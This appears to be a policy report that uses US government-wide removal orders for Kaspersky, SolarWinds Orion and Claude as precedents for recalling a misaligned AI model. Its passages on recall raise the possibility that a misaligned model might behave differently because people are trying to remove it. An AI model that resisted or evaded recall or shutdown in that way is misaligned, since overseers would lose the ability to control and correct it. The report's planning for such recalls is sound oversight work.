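# Government-wide removal orders for vendor software as precedents for recalling an AI model

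## What is a government-wide removal order, and why compare it with recalling an AI model?

A government-wide removal order requires many agencies at once to stop using, disconnect or delete a named product. The product is usually software, and officials usually order its removal because they have come to see it, or the company behind it, as a security risk. Such an order goes further than a ban on buying, which would still let agencies run the copies they already have.

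The United States has had five prominent cases since 2017. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees the security of civilian agencies' computers, ordered those agencies to remove antivirus and other security products made by Kaspersky, a Russian company it no longer trusted as a supplier. In December 2020 DHS ordered them to disconnect Orion, a network-management program from the Texas company SolarWinds, after intruders had hidden malicious code in its updates. In December 2022 Congress passed a law to remove the video app TikTok from government devices, out of concern that the Chinese state could access data held by the app's owner, ByteDance. From 2025 federal agencies and state governments barred DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI chatbot, over a similar concern. In February 2026 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Claude, an AI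 model made by the American company Anthropic, after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on contract terms.

In that last dispute, the government argues that no supplier may hold a veto over lawful military operations, and that a company that wanted one might tamper with its model. Anthropic argues in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government punished the company for its public stand on AI safety. A judge in California ruled for Anthropic over the summer, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September under a different statute (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The removal order did not rest on any finding that Claude had misbehaved. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national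 security than any other "black box" model, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Who issues an order, and what makes agencies obey

Congress defined DHS's two instruments in federal information security law. The US Code's *Title 44* describes a binding operational directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" meant to protect federal information and systems from a known or reasonably suspected security threat, vulnerability or risk. The directive must be consistent with the policies of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that controls agency spending, and the head of that office can revise or repeal it if it is not.

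An emergency directive is faster but has a higher threshold. Under Title 44 of the US Code, if there is a substantial threat to an agency's information security, the Secretary of Homeland Security may order the head of the agency to take "any lawful action with respect to the ...", including a system that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf. The Secretary must give reasons, state how long the directive will last, choose the least intrusive means available and keep the duration as short as practicable. On paper, then, an emergency directive suits an emergency shutdown better than a permanent ban.

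Removal is an unusual use of these powers. In *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted eight binding operational directives issued between 2015 and 2019 and one emergency directive. Most of them required agencies to fix flaws or tighten settings. Only the Kaspersky directive was meant to remove one company's products.

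Congress requires agency heads to comply with both kinds of directive. The US Code leaves enforcement to the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' spending and enforces compliance largely through its power over their budgets. Neither kind of directive applies to national security systems, the legal category for systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

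Congress added another route in 2018 with a law that uses "removal order" as a legal term. Under the US Code's *Title 41*, a council of agencies can recommend that the government remove a product from its systems, exclude a supplier from future purchases, or both. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and the most tightly held classified systems. All three must sign for a ban to cover the whole government. Inside Government Contracts (2025) described the first public order under this law, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in September 2025 against the software company Acronis. The order was not government-wide, because it covered only intelligence agencies and certain classified systems.

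Congress put the TikTok ban in a statute and gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to write the detailed rules. President Trump announced the Claude order in a social media post, and agencies began acting on it the same day. Neither order used a DHS directive or the 2018 council.

### Find, plan, remove, verify

Whatever its legal form, a removal order requires agencies to find the product, plan how to do without it, remove it, and show that it is gone. DHS's Kaspersky directive, *Removal of Kaspersky-branded Products*, sets out these four stages one by one.

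Agencies first had 30 days to find any Kaspersky products on their systems. Each agency had to send DHS a list of the products, the number of endpoints affected (individual computers and other devices), and an account of how it had searched. The account matters because a poor search can find nothing even when the software is present. An agency that found nothing had to tell DHS so.

The plan was due by day 60. Agencies had to describe what the affected machines were for, list their agreements with Kaspersky, estimate costs, propose replacements and set a timeline. They also had to name any security protections they would lose. This is an obvious worry with antivirus software, because the product being removed was protecting the machine. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a list of the tasks that would stop or go back to people once the model was removed.

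Removal began at day 90, and DHS set no common deadline for finishing it. Agencies followed the timelines in their own plans and reported progress every 30 days until they were done. "Removal" can mean blocking a service at the firewall, disconnecting a server, uninstalling a program or deleting every stored copy. Blocking a service is much easier to do, and to undo, than deleting every copy.

DHS said it would verify compliance using agencies' own reports and independent checks. Self-reported compliance is an agency's statement that it has carried out an order, before anyone else has checked. Under the draft procedure that GAO examined, DHS could close a directive once it had validated that every agency had met every requirement, but GAO found that DHS did not check agencies' reports consistently.

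Even for a single order, the time compliance took depends on which step is measured. For Kaspersky it could be 30 days (the search), 90 days (the start of removal) or about ten months (from the directive to its formal closure in July 2018). Some of the delay was not technical. During the 90 days, DHS gave the supplier and other companies with a commercial stake until 3 November to respond (Federal Register, 2017), and it kept the option of changing course before removal started.

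The Claude order produced a similar range of times. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, announced on the day of the order that it had blocked access to Claude. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave military organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The first figure is the time taken to block access and the second is a deadline for full removal, so they don't show that one agency was faster than the other. Agencies in a hurry can also carry out the stages out of order. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on the Monday after the order it was telling employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which belongs to the earlier stages of finding and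 planning.

Contractors add further delay, because they can comply with the 2018 law and still learn of an order weeks after it is issued. Inside Government Contracts explained that contractors whose agreements contain the relevant clause must check a government website for new orders at least once every three months.

### What recalling a model would involve

Recalling an AI model means withdrawing it from its users by switching it off, deleting it or replacing it with another. The model is a file of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it.

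This report considers the recall of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. The California court treated it as undisputed that large language models, including Claude, "can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people that ...". Under a strict reading of the definition, every such model is sometimes misaligned. A recall would therefore depend on somebody judging that the behaviour was bad enough, or hard enough to predict, that users should not have the model at all.

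How a recall would work depends first on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on servers its developer controls, and users reach it over a network. The developer can cut off users' access, and an agency can block its own connection without waiting for the developer.

A delivered model runs in an environment that the customer or a contractor controls, so the developer may be unable to switch it off. Anthropic told the appeals court that it has no continuing access to Claude once a partner has deployed it for military operations, and can influence the model only before then. Whoever runs the servers has to remove the model. Users can easily miss this distinction because a chat window looks the same whether the model runs in the developer's data centre or on a contractor's private cloud.

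Embedded use means that one company's product sits inside another's, and the end user may not know it is there. The DHS directive on Kaspersky did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. For AI models, it is even less clear what counts as embedded. The California court noted that defence contractors supply the government with products that integrate Claude and with products they created using Anthropic's technology. If Claude were recalled, a program that sends it questions would stop working properly, but a program that Claude helped to write would keep working, and any fault the model had put into its code would remain.

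The existing powers also may not fit the recall of an AI model. The US Code defines information security as protecting the integrity, confidentiality and availability of information. A model that leaked files or altered records would easily fall within that definition. One that gave officials subtly slanted advice might not, although DHS could argue that it posed a "risk" to the integrity of agency information. The military's supply-chain statute looks like a worse fit. It allows a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's products could endanger national security, but the definition requires a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert a system. A model can be misaligned without an adversary's involvement, and even its developer may not have expected it.

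These orders are useful precedents mostly because the same people would carry out a government-wide recall of an AI model. The same information officers would search the same networks, ask the same contractors what their products contained, and report to the same overseers. If they could not say within a month where an antivirus program was running, it would take a good argument to show that they could do so for a model. The orders are a weaker guide to how the supplier would act. Kaspersky, ByteDance and Anthropic each opposed the official decision against them, whereas the developer of a misaligned model might well be the first to discover the problem and ask for the model back. That would probably make the recall of a hosted model faster than any removal on record, but it would help less with a delivered model. A misaligned model might also behave differently because people were trying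 to remove it, which nobody had reason to expect of the five products.

### Three questions for each case

The first question about each order is how long it took, and answering it requires knowing which of the four stages each date belongs to. It also requires distinguishing deadlines from the dates agencies actually finished, because the deadlines are often better documented.

The removal may also have been incomplete. Agencies may have missed copies, officials may have granted exemptions (permission to keep using a banned product for a stated purpose), and the order may never have covered embedded use. Any figure for completeness is only as reliable as the check behind it. "All agencies have complied" can mean that an inspector scanned the networks, or that every agency sent in a form.

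The last question is which systems the order covered. An order can reach every civilian agency and still leave out the systems where a failure would do the most damage, or give them more time to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that the President told agencies to stop using Claude at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies cleared to work in classified settings.

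## How long did it take to remove Kaspersky software, and what was missed?

Civilian agencies took 208 days to report to DHS that they either had no Kaspersky products or had acted to remove them. DHS issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01 on 13 September 2017, and every agency had reported by 9 April 2018, according to *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban* (Brewster, 2019). The figure relies on what agencies told DHS and covers only products sold under Kaspersky's own name, because the directive excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' equipment. In 2024, security researchers could still see several federal organisations contacting Kaspersky's servers.

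The table counts each later step from the day of the directive.

| Date | Days after the directive | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2017 | 30 | Agencies' search reports fall due |
| 12 November 2017 | 60 | Removal plans fall due |
| 12 December 2017 | 90 | Agencies must begin removal; the President signs a wider ban into law |
| 9 April 2018 | 208 | All civilian agencies have reported that they have no Kaspersky products or have acted to remove them |
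| July 2018 | 291 to 321 | DHS closes the directive |
| 1 October 2018 | 383 | The wider ban takes effect |
| 30 November 2018 | 443 | An appeals court rejects Kaspersky's challenge |
| 14 June 2024 | 2,466 | The Commerce Department decides to ban sales in the United States |
| 30 September 2024 | 2,574 | Kaspersky may no longer supply updates to US customers |

### Day 90 was the start of removal

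Some accounts of the directive got its last deadline wrong. On the day the Department of Homeland Security issued it, Fortune (2017) reported that agencies had to stop using Kaspersky completely within 90 days. Lamar Smith, a Texas congressman, said much the same at a hearing on 14 November 2017 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Bolstering the Government's Cybersecurity*, 2018). The full text, in the department's *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017), required agencies only to "begin to implement the agency plan of action" at 90 days, so an agency with a slow plan could have met every deadline and still been running Kaspersky the following summer.

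Sources also disagree about the deadlines. GAO put the second and third at 13 November and 13 December, a day later than a strict count gives. Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017) put them at 19 November and 19 December, apparently counting from the day the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Jeanette Manfra, then DHS's assistant secretary for cybersecurity, testified on 14 November that some agencies had not yet sent in their plans, in some cases because they had gone ahead with removal. Those plans were two days overdue by the strict count, but not yet due by Nextgov's date. Later that month she told Nextgov that agencies were at "100 percent on the first two phases".

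The wait before removal gave Kaspersky time to respond, and DHS extended the company's deadline by a week, to 10 November. Clay Higgins, a Louisiana congressman, asked Manfra what could persuade DHS to keep the product, and she said it would take information the department had not previously considered. Kaspersky had offered to let officials inspect its source code, but Manfra thought that would not be enough. Some agencies removed the software ahead of schedule, without waiting for the outcome.

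### Why DHS acted, and what it left out

DHS was worried about Russia and about what any antivirus program can do. Manfra (2017), in *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive*, cited ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence. She also cited Russian laws that let intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept traffic crossing Russian networks. These concerns were more serious because antivirus software has broad access to a computer's files and runs with high privileges. Kaspersky's software could upload files to servers in Russia, depending on its settings, and it could carry out instructions from the company's headquarters, according to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can't Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks*.

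DHS did not have to show that any of this had happened, because the law lets it act on a risk it reasonably suspects. Manfra told the committee that the department had no conclusive evidence of a breach of federal networks through Kaspersky's products, and Kaspersky Lab later used her answer against the government in court. In the best-known incident, Kaspersky's software copied classified documents from the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor. The company said the program had flagged a hacking tool in the same archive, and that Eugene Kaspersky, its founder, ordered staff to delete their copy once he found out. Officials judging an AI model could likewise have good reason to worry about what it might do but little proof of actual harm.

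Besides national security systems, which were exempt by law, the directive left out two Kaspersky services, Threat Intelligence and Security Training, presumably because neither gave an antivirus program control over a government computer. It also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and Manfra said her department was still trying to understand where that code was. The directive covered systems that contractors ran on an agency's behalf, so agencies could not comply by searching only their own buildings.

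### What the searches found

By the hearing on day 62, 96 of 102 agencies had reported, and about 15% of those, or roughly 14 agencies, had found Kaspersky products. That percentage counts an agency with one affected laptop the same as an agency with thousands. Manfra did not tell the committee how many machines the agencies had found, although every agency had to give DHS a count.

In Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017), Manfra explained that the software usually came pre-installed on computers these agencies had bought in bulk. Someone searching purchase records for the company's name would have missed those copies.

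NASA's case shows another limit of the figure. The agency had used Symantec as its standard antivirus since 2010, and its procurement office had no record of buying Kaspersky. Yet between January 2013 and mid-August 2017, it found Kaspersky already on a small number of machines and removed it each time. On 13 October 2017, NASA told DHS that it had none. It was presumably counted among the 85% of agencies with nothing to report, though a few of its machines had been running Kaspersky not long before. Renee Wynn, NASA's chief information officer, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that the agency had previously had only a fragmented view of its roughly 160,000 components. New monitoring tools from DHS were giving it a fuller one.

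The six agencies that missed the first deadline were very small, some with only six to ten people, and lacked the means to search their own systems. DHS helped them scan their networks, and all six had finished by late November. Manfra refused to name them in public, partly because an attacker might then learn where the software was still running.

The 208 days also leave out about three years of concern before the order. Manfra first heard concerns about Kaspersky around 2014, and DHS and some other security-minded agencies removed the software from their own systems in response to classified warnings. Other civilian agencies were less able to use classified information when deciding what to buy, and agencies could still buy Kaspersky through government-wide contracts until July 2017. When Barry Loudermilk, a Georgia congressman, asked why the government had taken three years to act, Manfra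 replied that DHS had tried briefings and other tools first, and that she "was not satisfied with the progress".

### From removal plans to "complete"

GAO examined twelve civilian agencies that had each spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in a year. Ten found no Kaspersky products. One removed its Kaspersky products before the planning deadline and the other finished on 6 December 2017, day 84, so both were done before the directive required agencies to start removal. Agencies of that size could evidently remove Kaspersky's own products within three months. The sample doesn't show why the government as a whole needed until April, because none of the twelve took that long and GAO's spending threshold excluded the tiny agencies that had struggled with the search.

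When officials said agencies were complying, they did not always mean that the software had been removed. According to Nextgov's *Kaspersky is Off All Federal Networks but Remains on Contractor Systems* (2018), Manfra said in early 2018 that every agency was complying, but she did not say that the software was gone. On 8 May, day 237, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that Kaspersky remained on some contractors' systems and that removal there was "pretty advanced". The directive covered systems that contractors ran for an agency, so either Nielsen was talking about other systems or some agencies had reported too soon.

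It was also unclear what counted as removing the software from a single machine. At the November hearing, Higgins cited a cybersecurity specialist, Troy Newman, who had advised the committee that uninstalling a program does not guarantee that every component is gone. Newman recommended uninstalling Kaspersky at once and replacing the hard drive later. Wynn would not say whether that was necessary, and answered that "cybersecurity is never a 100 percent deal". DHS had not prescribed a method in the directive, so an agency could report the same result whether it ran the uninstaller or destroyed the drive.

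### Kaspersky code in other companies' products

Congress moved to close the largest gap before most agencies had to start removing anything. President Trump signed the annual defence authorization act on day 90, 12 December 2017 (Fortune, *Donald Trump Signs Federal Ban on Kaspersky Lab Software*, 2017). From 1 October 2018, section 1634 of the act banned federal agencies from using hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or supplied "in whole or in part". The words "in part" extended the ban to products sold under another company's name that contained some Kaspersky code.

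Many other companies' products contained Kaspersky's malware detection because Kaspersky sold software development kits that let them build it in. Its website listed scores of technology partners. The Daily Beast found that they included Amazon, Microsoft and makers of network equipment such as D-Link, Check Point and Allied Telesis. Allied Telesis was a major government supplier. Some partners had put Kaspersky's code in firewalls, the devices that screen traffic entering and leaving a network. An official might have to replace the firewall to remove the code.

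By late May 2018, four months before the deadline, officials were telling The Daily Beast that agencies could not meet it. One predicted the job would take "way longer than a year" and complained that Congress had provided no money for replacement equipment. Nielsen had told senators that many suppliers "weren't even aware they had Kaspersky on their systems and within their products". DHS was using assessments and modelling to work out where Kaspersky code might be. Two congressional sources doubted the department kept data on third-party products containing it.

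This account relies heavily on unnamed officials, and a company on Kaspersky's partner list did not necessarily sell an affected product to the government. Juniper, another equipment maker on the list, said that it had never shipped Kaspersky's code by default and that customers had to choose to activate it. Still, the basic difficulty the officials described is plausible. An agency can search its computers for a program called Kaspersky Anti-Virus, but it usually needs the manufacturer's help to find a component inside a sealed device, and in this case some manufacturers did not know whether their own devices contained Kaspersky code. In 2014 Ed Royce, a California congressman, introduced a bill that would have made government contractors disclose each component of their software, but Congress never passed it.

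In August 2019 a DHS spokesperson told Brewster that agencies had reported removing Kaspersky from third-party technology as well. If those reports were accurate, agencies had solved a problem in about a year that officials had called close to impossible.

### Contractors' own networks

DHS knew less about contractors than about agencies. Each agency decided which contractors' systems counted as federal systems and reported on those. Manfra was confident that the largest agencies had checked their contractors, but told the committee she could not claim full knowledge of every contractor the civilian government used.

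In June 2018, about nine months after the directive, an interim procurement rule applied section 1634 to federal contracts. Brewster explained that from that October, contractors could not use Kaspersky in any work with US agencies. The restriction applied only to that work, so a contractor could apparently keep the software on office computers that had nothing to do with a government contract. This makes the ban harder to check from outside, because someone who sees Kaspersky traffic leaving a contractor's network can't tell which machines are sending it or what they are for.

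### Kaspersky's lawsuits

Kaspersky sued over the directive in a complaint dated 18 December 2017, 96 days after the directive was issued (National Security Archive, 2018). According to SecurityWeek, the company argued that due process required DHS to let it respond before issuing the order, and in February 2018 it filed a second suit, against section 1634. Kaspersky also said the directive had damaged its reputation and its American sales.

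Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed both suits on 30 May 2018 (*Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al*, 2018). Kaspersky had no standing to bring the first suit, which challenged the directive, because a win would not have repaired its injury. Even if the judge had struck down the directive, section 1634 of the new statute would still have kept the company out of federal systems.

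In the second suit, Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. The government answered that Congress was protecting its own computers. The D.C. Circuit appeals court agreed with the government and upheld both dismissals in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). Under the court's reasoning, Kaspersky could lose even if it was entirely honest, because Russia could use its products to get into federal systems "with or without Kaspersky's willing cooperation" (quoted in ITPro's *Kaspersky loses Court of Appeals battle to reverse US government ban*).

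The lawsuits came too late to slow the removal. Agencies had reported completion 51 days before the first ruling, and DHS had closed the directive months before the second.

### Traces after 2018, and the ban on sales

The most direct challenge to the official account came on day 694. Expanse, which monitors internet traffic, looked for connections between servers that Kaspersky controlled and the networks of Expanse's customers and other organisations. It told Brewster that it had detected Kaspersky on two military networks, eight other government networks and the networks of 14 defence contractors. Its researchers thought a few employees might have brought the software in themselves, but they mostly blamed Kaspersky code inside other vendors' security equipment.

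DHS relied on agencies' reports of what they found when they searched for the software, while Expanse watched for traffic and inferred what was causing it. An agency could have removed every Kaspersky-branded program in good faith and still owned a firewall that contacted Kaspersky for updates. But such a firewall would contradict the further claim that agencies had cleared third-party products. Expanse had Defense Department backing and was in the business of finding things its customers had missed, so it had some credibility but also an interest in the result.

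Private companies could still buy Kaspersky software for nearly seven years after the directive. The Commerce Department ended that with a decision dated 14 June 2024. According to Fortune (2024), the department considered the company's objections and found its decision to ban the software "well supported". Its Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that Kaspersky was subject to the Russian government's control, and that the company's software could be used to install malicious code or withhold critical updates. The ban barred Kaspersky from making new agreements with US customers from 20 July, 2,502 days after the directive, and from sending updates from 30 September (Bonderud, *Time's up*). CISA, the DHS agency that now manages the directives, describes the new ban on its *BOD 17-01* web page as broader than the 2017 order because it has no exceptions.

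In 2017 DHS told users to remove the software, while in 2024 the Commerce Department told Kaspersky to stop providing it. Kaspersky could carry out the second order without visiting customers' offices, but the copies already there were not necessarily deleted. Those copies would become less useful as new malware appeared that they could not recognise. In September 2024 Kaspersky reportedly went further and used its automatic updates to replace its program on American customers' machines with another antivirus product, UltraAV, without warning them. Some people in national security circles questioned whether Kaspersky should have done this, and worried that it gave the company root-level access, meaning full control of a machine.

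In *The Impact of the Kaspersky Ban*, Umbelino and Olcott, researchers at the security company Bitsight, counted more than 2,500 US organisations contacting Kaspersky's update servers in mid-2024, before the ban, including several federal ones. Their follow-up study, *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, found that only 58% of the US organisations they had seen using Kaspersky earlier in the year appeared to have stopped by 30 November, two months after updates were supposed to end. In Germany, where the government had issued a warning but no ban, usage fell by 69%.

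Umbelino and Olcott also saw 19 government agencies in the United States still contacting the update servers on 30 November, day 2,635, though they did not say how many were federal. They acknowledged that some of that traffic may have come from people studying Kaspersky's servers rather than from computers running its software. An agency could find out by tracing each connection to the machine that made it.

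## How quickly was SolarWinds Orion disconnected, and what did that leave undone?

On the night of Sunday 13 December 2020, CISA, DHS's cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion in Emergency Directive 21-01. Every agency that had reported an affected version disconnected it within 72 hours of the order, according to Senate testimony by CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales (2021), in *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*. Removing the intruders who had come in through Orion took much longer, and CISA was still helping several agencies remove them in June 2021.

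### A tampered update

Network staff used Orion to monitor and manage an organisation's servers, network equipment and applications from one place. It needed access to much of what it monitored, and CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* says administrators commonly gave it "pervasive privileges". A retired senior official, quoted in FedScoop's *SolarWinds’ federal footprint is large, and compromise is a ‘nightmare scenario’*, said agencies put such tools in the most sensitive parts of their networks.

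Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service exploited that access by tampering with Orion before it reached customers. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) dates the break-in at SolarWinds to September 2019. The intruders first inserted test code into Orion. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder remote access, in a file that SolarWinds later distributed with Orion updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received the file, and they had reason to trust it because it carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature.

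Once installed, the file contacted an internet address, using traffic that resembled Orion's own. The intruders then replied only to the victims they wanted, sending a second address through which they controlled the server directly. Wales called organisations that received the tampered update "exposed" and those where the intruders went further "compromised".

The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds about the problem with Orion. Wales said the wider campaign, which included break-ins at government agencies, began in September 2019 or earlier.

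### Copy, disconnect, report by noon

CISA's directive, *ED 21-01*, covered every Orion version from 2019.4 to 2020.2.1 HF1. CISA was also able to give agencies the name of the file to look for and its hash, a digital fingerprint that identifies an exact copy.

Agencies with trained staff and the right tools had to copy the memory or operating system of each affected server before disconnecting it. Other agencies had to disconnect theirs immediately. The copies mattered because a computer loses what is in its memory when it powers down, and that may be the only trace of what an intruder ran. CISA later explained that "disconnected" meant off the network but still switched on for agencies that could make the copies or were looking for someone who could. Officials recalling a misaligned model would face a similar choice, since deleting it at once could destroy the best evidence of what it had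 been doing.

Agencies then had to disconnect or power down Orion immediately, block outside traffic to and from any machine that had run it, and remove any accounts the intruders controlled. SolarWinds was already working on a fix, but CISA told agencies not to install it until they heard more. CISA considered disconnection "the only known mitigation measure currently available".

CISA (2020) required every agency running SolarWinds products to submit a completion report by noon on Monday 14 December. Each department's chief information officer had to attest that the affected devices were off the network or powered down. According to ClearanceJobs' *Pull the Plug* (2020), the reporting form covered how many copies of the software the agency had found, whether staff had made forensic copies first, and what obstacles they had met.

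As with Kaspersky, the order reached systems that contractors ran for civilian agencies, but not national security systems or military and intelligence networks.

### What the 72-hour figure counts

Wales's figure of 100% refers only to agencies that reported using an affected version. In his written testimony, he did not say how many agencies that was or how many met the noon deadline, although CISA had asked each agency for a report. The documented time is therefore three days, though some agencies may well have finished overnight.

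Contract records give a rough idea of the number. FedScoop reported that at least 32 agencies had bought Orion since 2006, based on a search by The Pulse of GovCon, a market research firm. The list includes the Army and Navy, which the directive did not cover, and some buyers may have stopped using the product. The search probably also missed some purchases, because the 204 known contracts included contracts with 48 different resellers. *Prevention, Response, and Recovery* (Wales, 2021), testimony given that May, put the total number of civilian agencies at 102. These figures don't show whether "100%" meant 20 agencies or 60.

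An agency that had overlooked its copy of Orion would not have counted against the 100%. Such oversights were probably less common than with Kaspersky, which often came pre-installed on computers bought in bulk, because network staff would usually know what software ran their network. Still, agencies kept poor records of their technology. *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (D'Souza, 2021) reported GAO's finding that 19 of 23 civilian agencies had no approach to identifying and documenting their technology supply chains. CISA could not easily check for itself either because, according to Wales, it had traditionally monitored only internet traffic and left agencies to monitor activity inside their own networks.

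Any overlooked copy of Orion became less dangerous on the second day. By 15 December, Microsoft and other companies had redirected the internet address that the tampered file contacted, so the intruders could no longer use it to take control of new victims. The change took effect for every customer at once, including those that had not yet touched their servers, but it did not help networks where the intruders had already switched to another address. CISA warned that in those cases "infection will likely continue".

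### Why agencies could move faster than with Kaspersky

The orders' deadlines explain part of the difference. DHS gave agencies 90 days before they had to start removing Kaspersky, partly so that it could hear the company's objections, while CISA gave them one night to disconnect Orion. CISA was responding to an attack in progress, and SolarWinds was itself a victim.

Disconnecting Orion was also a smaller job than removing Kaspersky's antivirus. CISA could name the affected Orion versions, and Orion ran on servers that network staff managed, while Kaspersky's software could be on any employee's laptop. An agency could comply with the Orion order by unplugging a server and leaving the software on its disk. The Kaspersky directive required removal, so the two times are for different amounts of work.

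Agencies could also manage without Orion for a while. A network keeps carrying traffic when its monitoring tool is off, although staff may take longer to notice and trace faults. But agencies lost a view of their networks just as they had to search them for intruders. An agency that relied on an AI model to process applications would find removal harder, because the work would stop until people or another model took over.

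Wales did not estimate the cost of the lost monitoring in either of his written statements. The day after the order, the retired official who spoke to FedScoop guessed that cleaning up the whole incident would take months and perhaps cost millions of dollars. FedScoop added that any agency giving up Orion permanently would need to replace it.

Some of the disruption turned out to be unnecessary. On 18 December, CISA announced that several versions within its original range did not contain the backdoor (*CISA's Emergency Directive 21-01 Older Supplemental Guidance*, 2020). By then, agencies that had disconnected those versions had gone up to five days without Orion's monitoring. Accepting that disruption in order to act quickly seems reasonable, given that CISA did not yet know which versions were safe.

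### Conditions for putting Orion back

CISA planned from the start for agencies to use Orion again. In its 18 December guidance, it let them reconnect clean versions if the server had never run a tampered one and a search of the network had found no sign of the intruders. They also had to keep Orion off the internet. Because CISA still barred them from installing SolarWinds' updates, they had to accept the risk of running old software.

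CISA reversed that last instruction twelve days later, on 30 December. The National Security Agency had examined a new release, 2020.2.1 HF2, and confirmed that it eliminated the malicious code. CISA gave agencies until the close of business the next day to install the release on every copy of Orion still connected to their networks.

The fullest guidance came on 6 January 2021. CISA sorted networks into three categories, according to what the intruders had done there.

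| Category | What had happened on the network | Could the agency use Orion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It had never run a tampered version | Yes, after updating and securing it |
| 2 | It had run a tampered version, but forensic analysis showed at most the first automatic contact with the intruders | Yes, after a full rebuild, a change of credentials and an update to CISA |
| 3 | It had run a tampered version, and there was evidence of further activity by the intruders | Only after consulting CISA; until then the servers stayed disconnected |

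To qualify for Category 2, an agency had to show that the intruders had gone no further. If it could not do forensic analysis or search for known signs of the attack, it had to assume a breach and call in outside help. CISA also required agencies to isolate any backups of tampered versions so nobody would restore the backdoor by accident.

Every agency that kept Orion had to block its access to the internet, store its logs for at least 180 days and install later updates within 48 hours. Even so, CISA warned that the fixed version might not be safe. The intruders had spent a long time inside the process SolarWinds used to build Orion, and probably knew the code well enough to find other weaknesses. A developer returning a recalled AI model to service could face a similar doubt, because fixing the behaviour people had noticed would not prove that the developer had fixed its cause.

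CISA also held agencies responsible for finding Orion on other organisations' servers. Each agency had to list every system that an outside host ran for it, including those in the cloud, and ask the host directly about tampered versions of Orion. CISA was working with FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, but knew that some hosts had no FedRAMP authorisation.

If a commercial host confirmed that it had run a tampered version, the agency had to report a cybersecurity incident and identify the data involved. If the host was another federal agency, the host made the report. CISA first spelled out the duty to contact hosts on 18 December, after the 72 hours had passed, so the 100% figure may leave out some copies on outside servers.

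### Getting the intruders out

In early January, the FBI, CISA and two intelligence bodies jointly said that the intruders had gone beyond the first backdoor at "fewer than ten" agencies (CISA's *Joint Statement*, 2021). By March, Wales had confirmed nine. He later specified that the intruders had taken data from these agencies or moved across their networks.

Disconnecting Orion could not undo the breaches at those nine agencies. The intruders could use the powerful accounts on an Orion server to reach other systems. In some cases they stole the certificate an organisation uses to vouch for its own users, and then forged login tokens that email and other cloud services accepted as genuine. Those tokens would work whether or not Orion was running.

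The intruders also used ways in other than Orion. Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021) reported a CISA official's estimate that 30% of the campaign's victims did not use SolarWinds. CISA's investigators found that the intruders had sometimes guessed passwords or exploited poorly secured administrator accounts.

CISA therefore defined an affected network by what Orion could reach, including every computer that had a trust relationship with Orion or shared any login credentials with it. The original directive had gone further, telling agencies to treat every machine Orion monitored as compromised and rebuild it, but CISA replaced that requirement in January with the three categories. For an AI model, the equivalent network would include every system the model could log in to or change. An agency without a record of the model's permissions would struggle to identify those systems.

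CISA began issuing eviction guidance in March 2021. On 22 April it gave Category 3 agencies until noon on 16 July, 215 days after the directive, to complete the work. Agencies that could not finish in time could submit a plan with a later date, and any that discovered further activity afterwards had 90 days from the discovery.

Evicting the intruders was far more disruptive than disconnecting Orion. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021) told agencies to cut their entire network off from the internet for three to five days. During the eviction, they had to remove known malware, rebuild the machines the intruders had altered, and reset passwords across the network. The order of these steps mattered because an intruder with one remaining way in could undo the rest. If the intruders had taken over the system that controlled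 everyone's logins, CISA thought rebuilding the whole environment would often be safest.

Staff also had to plan how to evict the intruders, who had targeted the email accounts of IT and incident-response staff, without using the compromised network. *CISA Made Progress*, an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that CISA lacked adequate backup communications, staff and secure space for its own part in this work.

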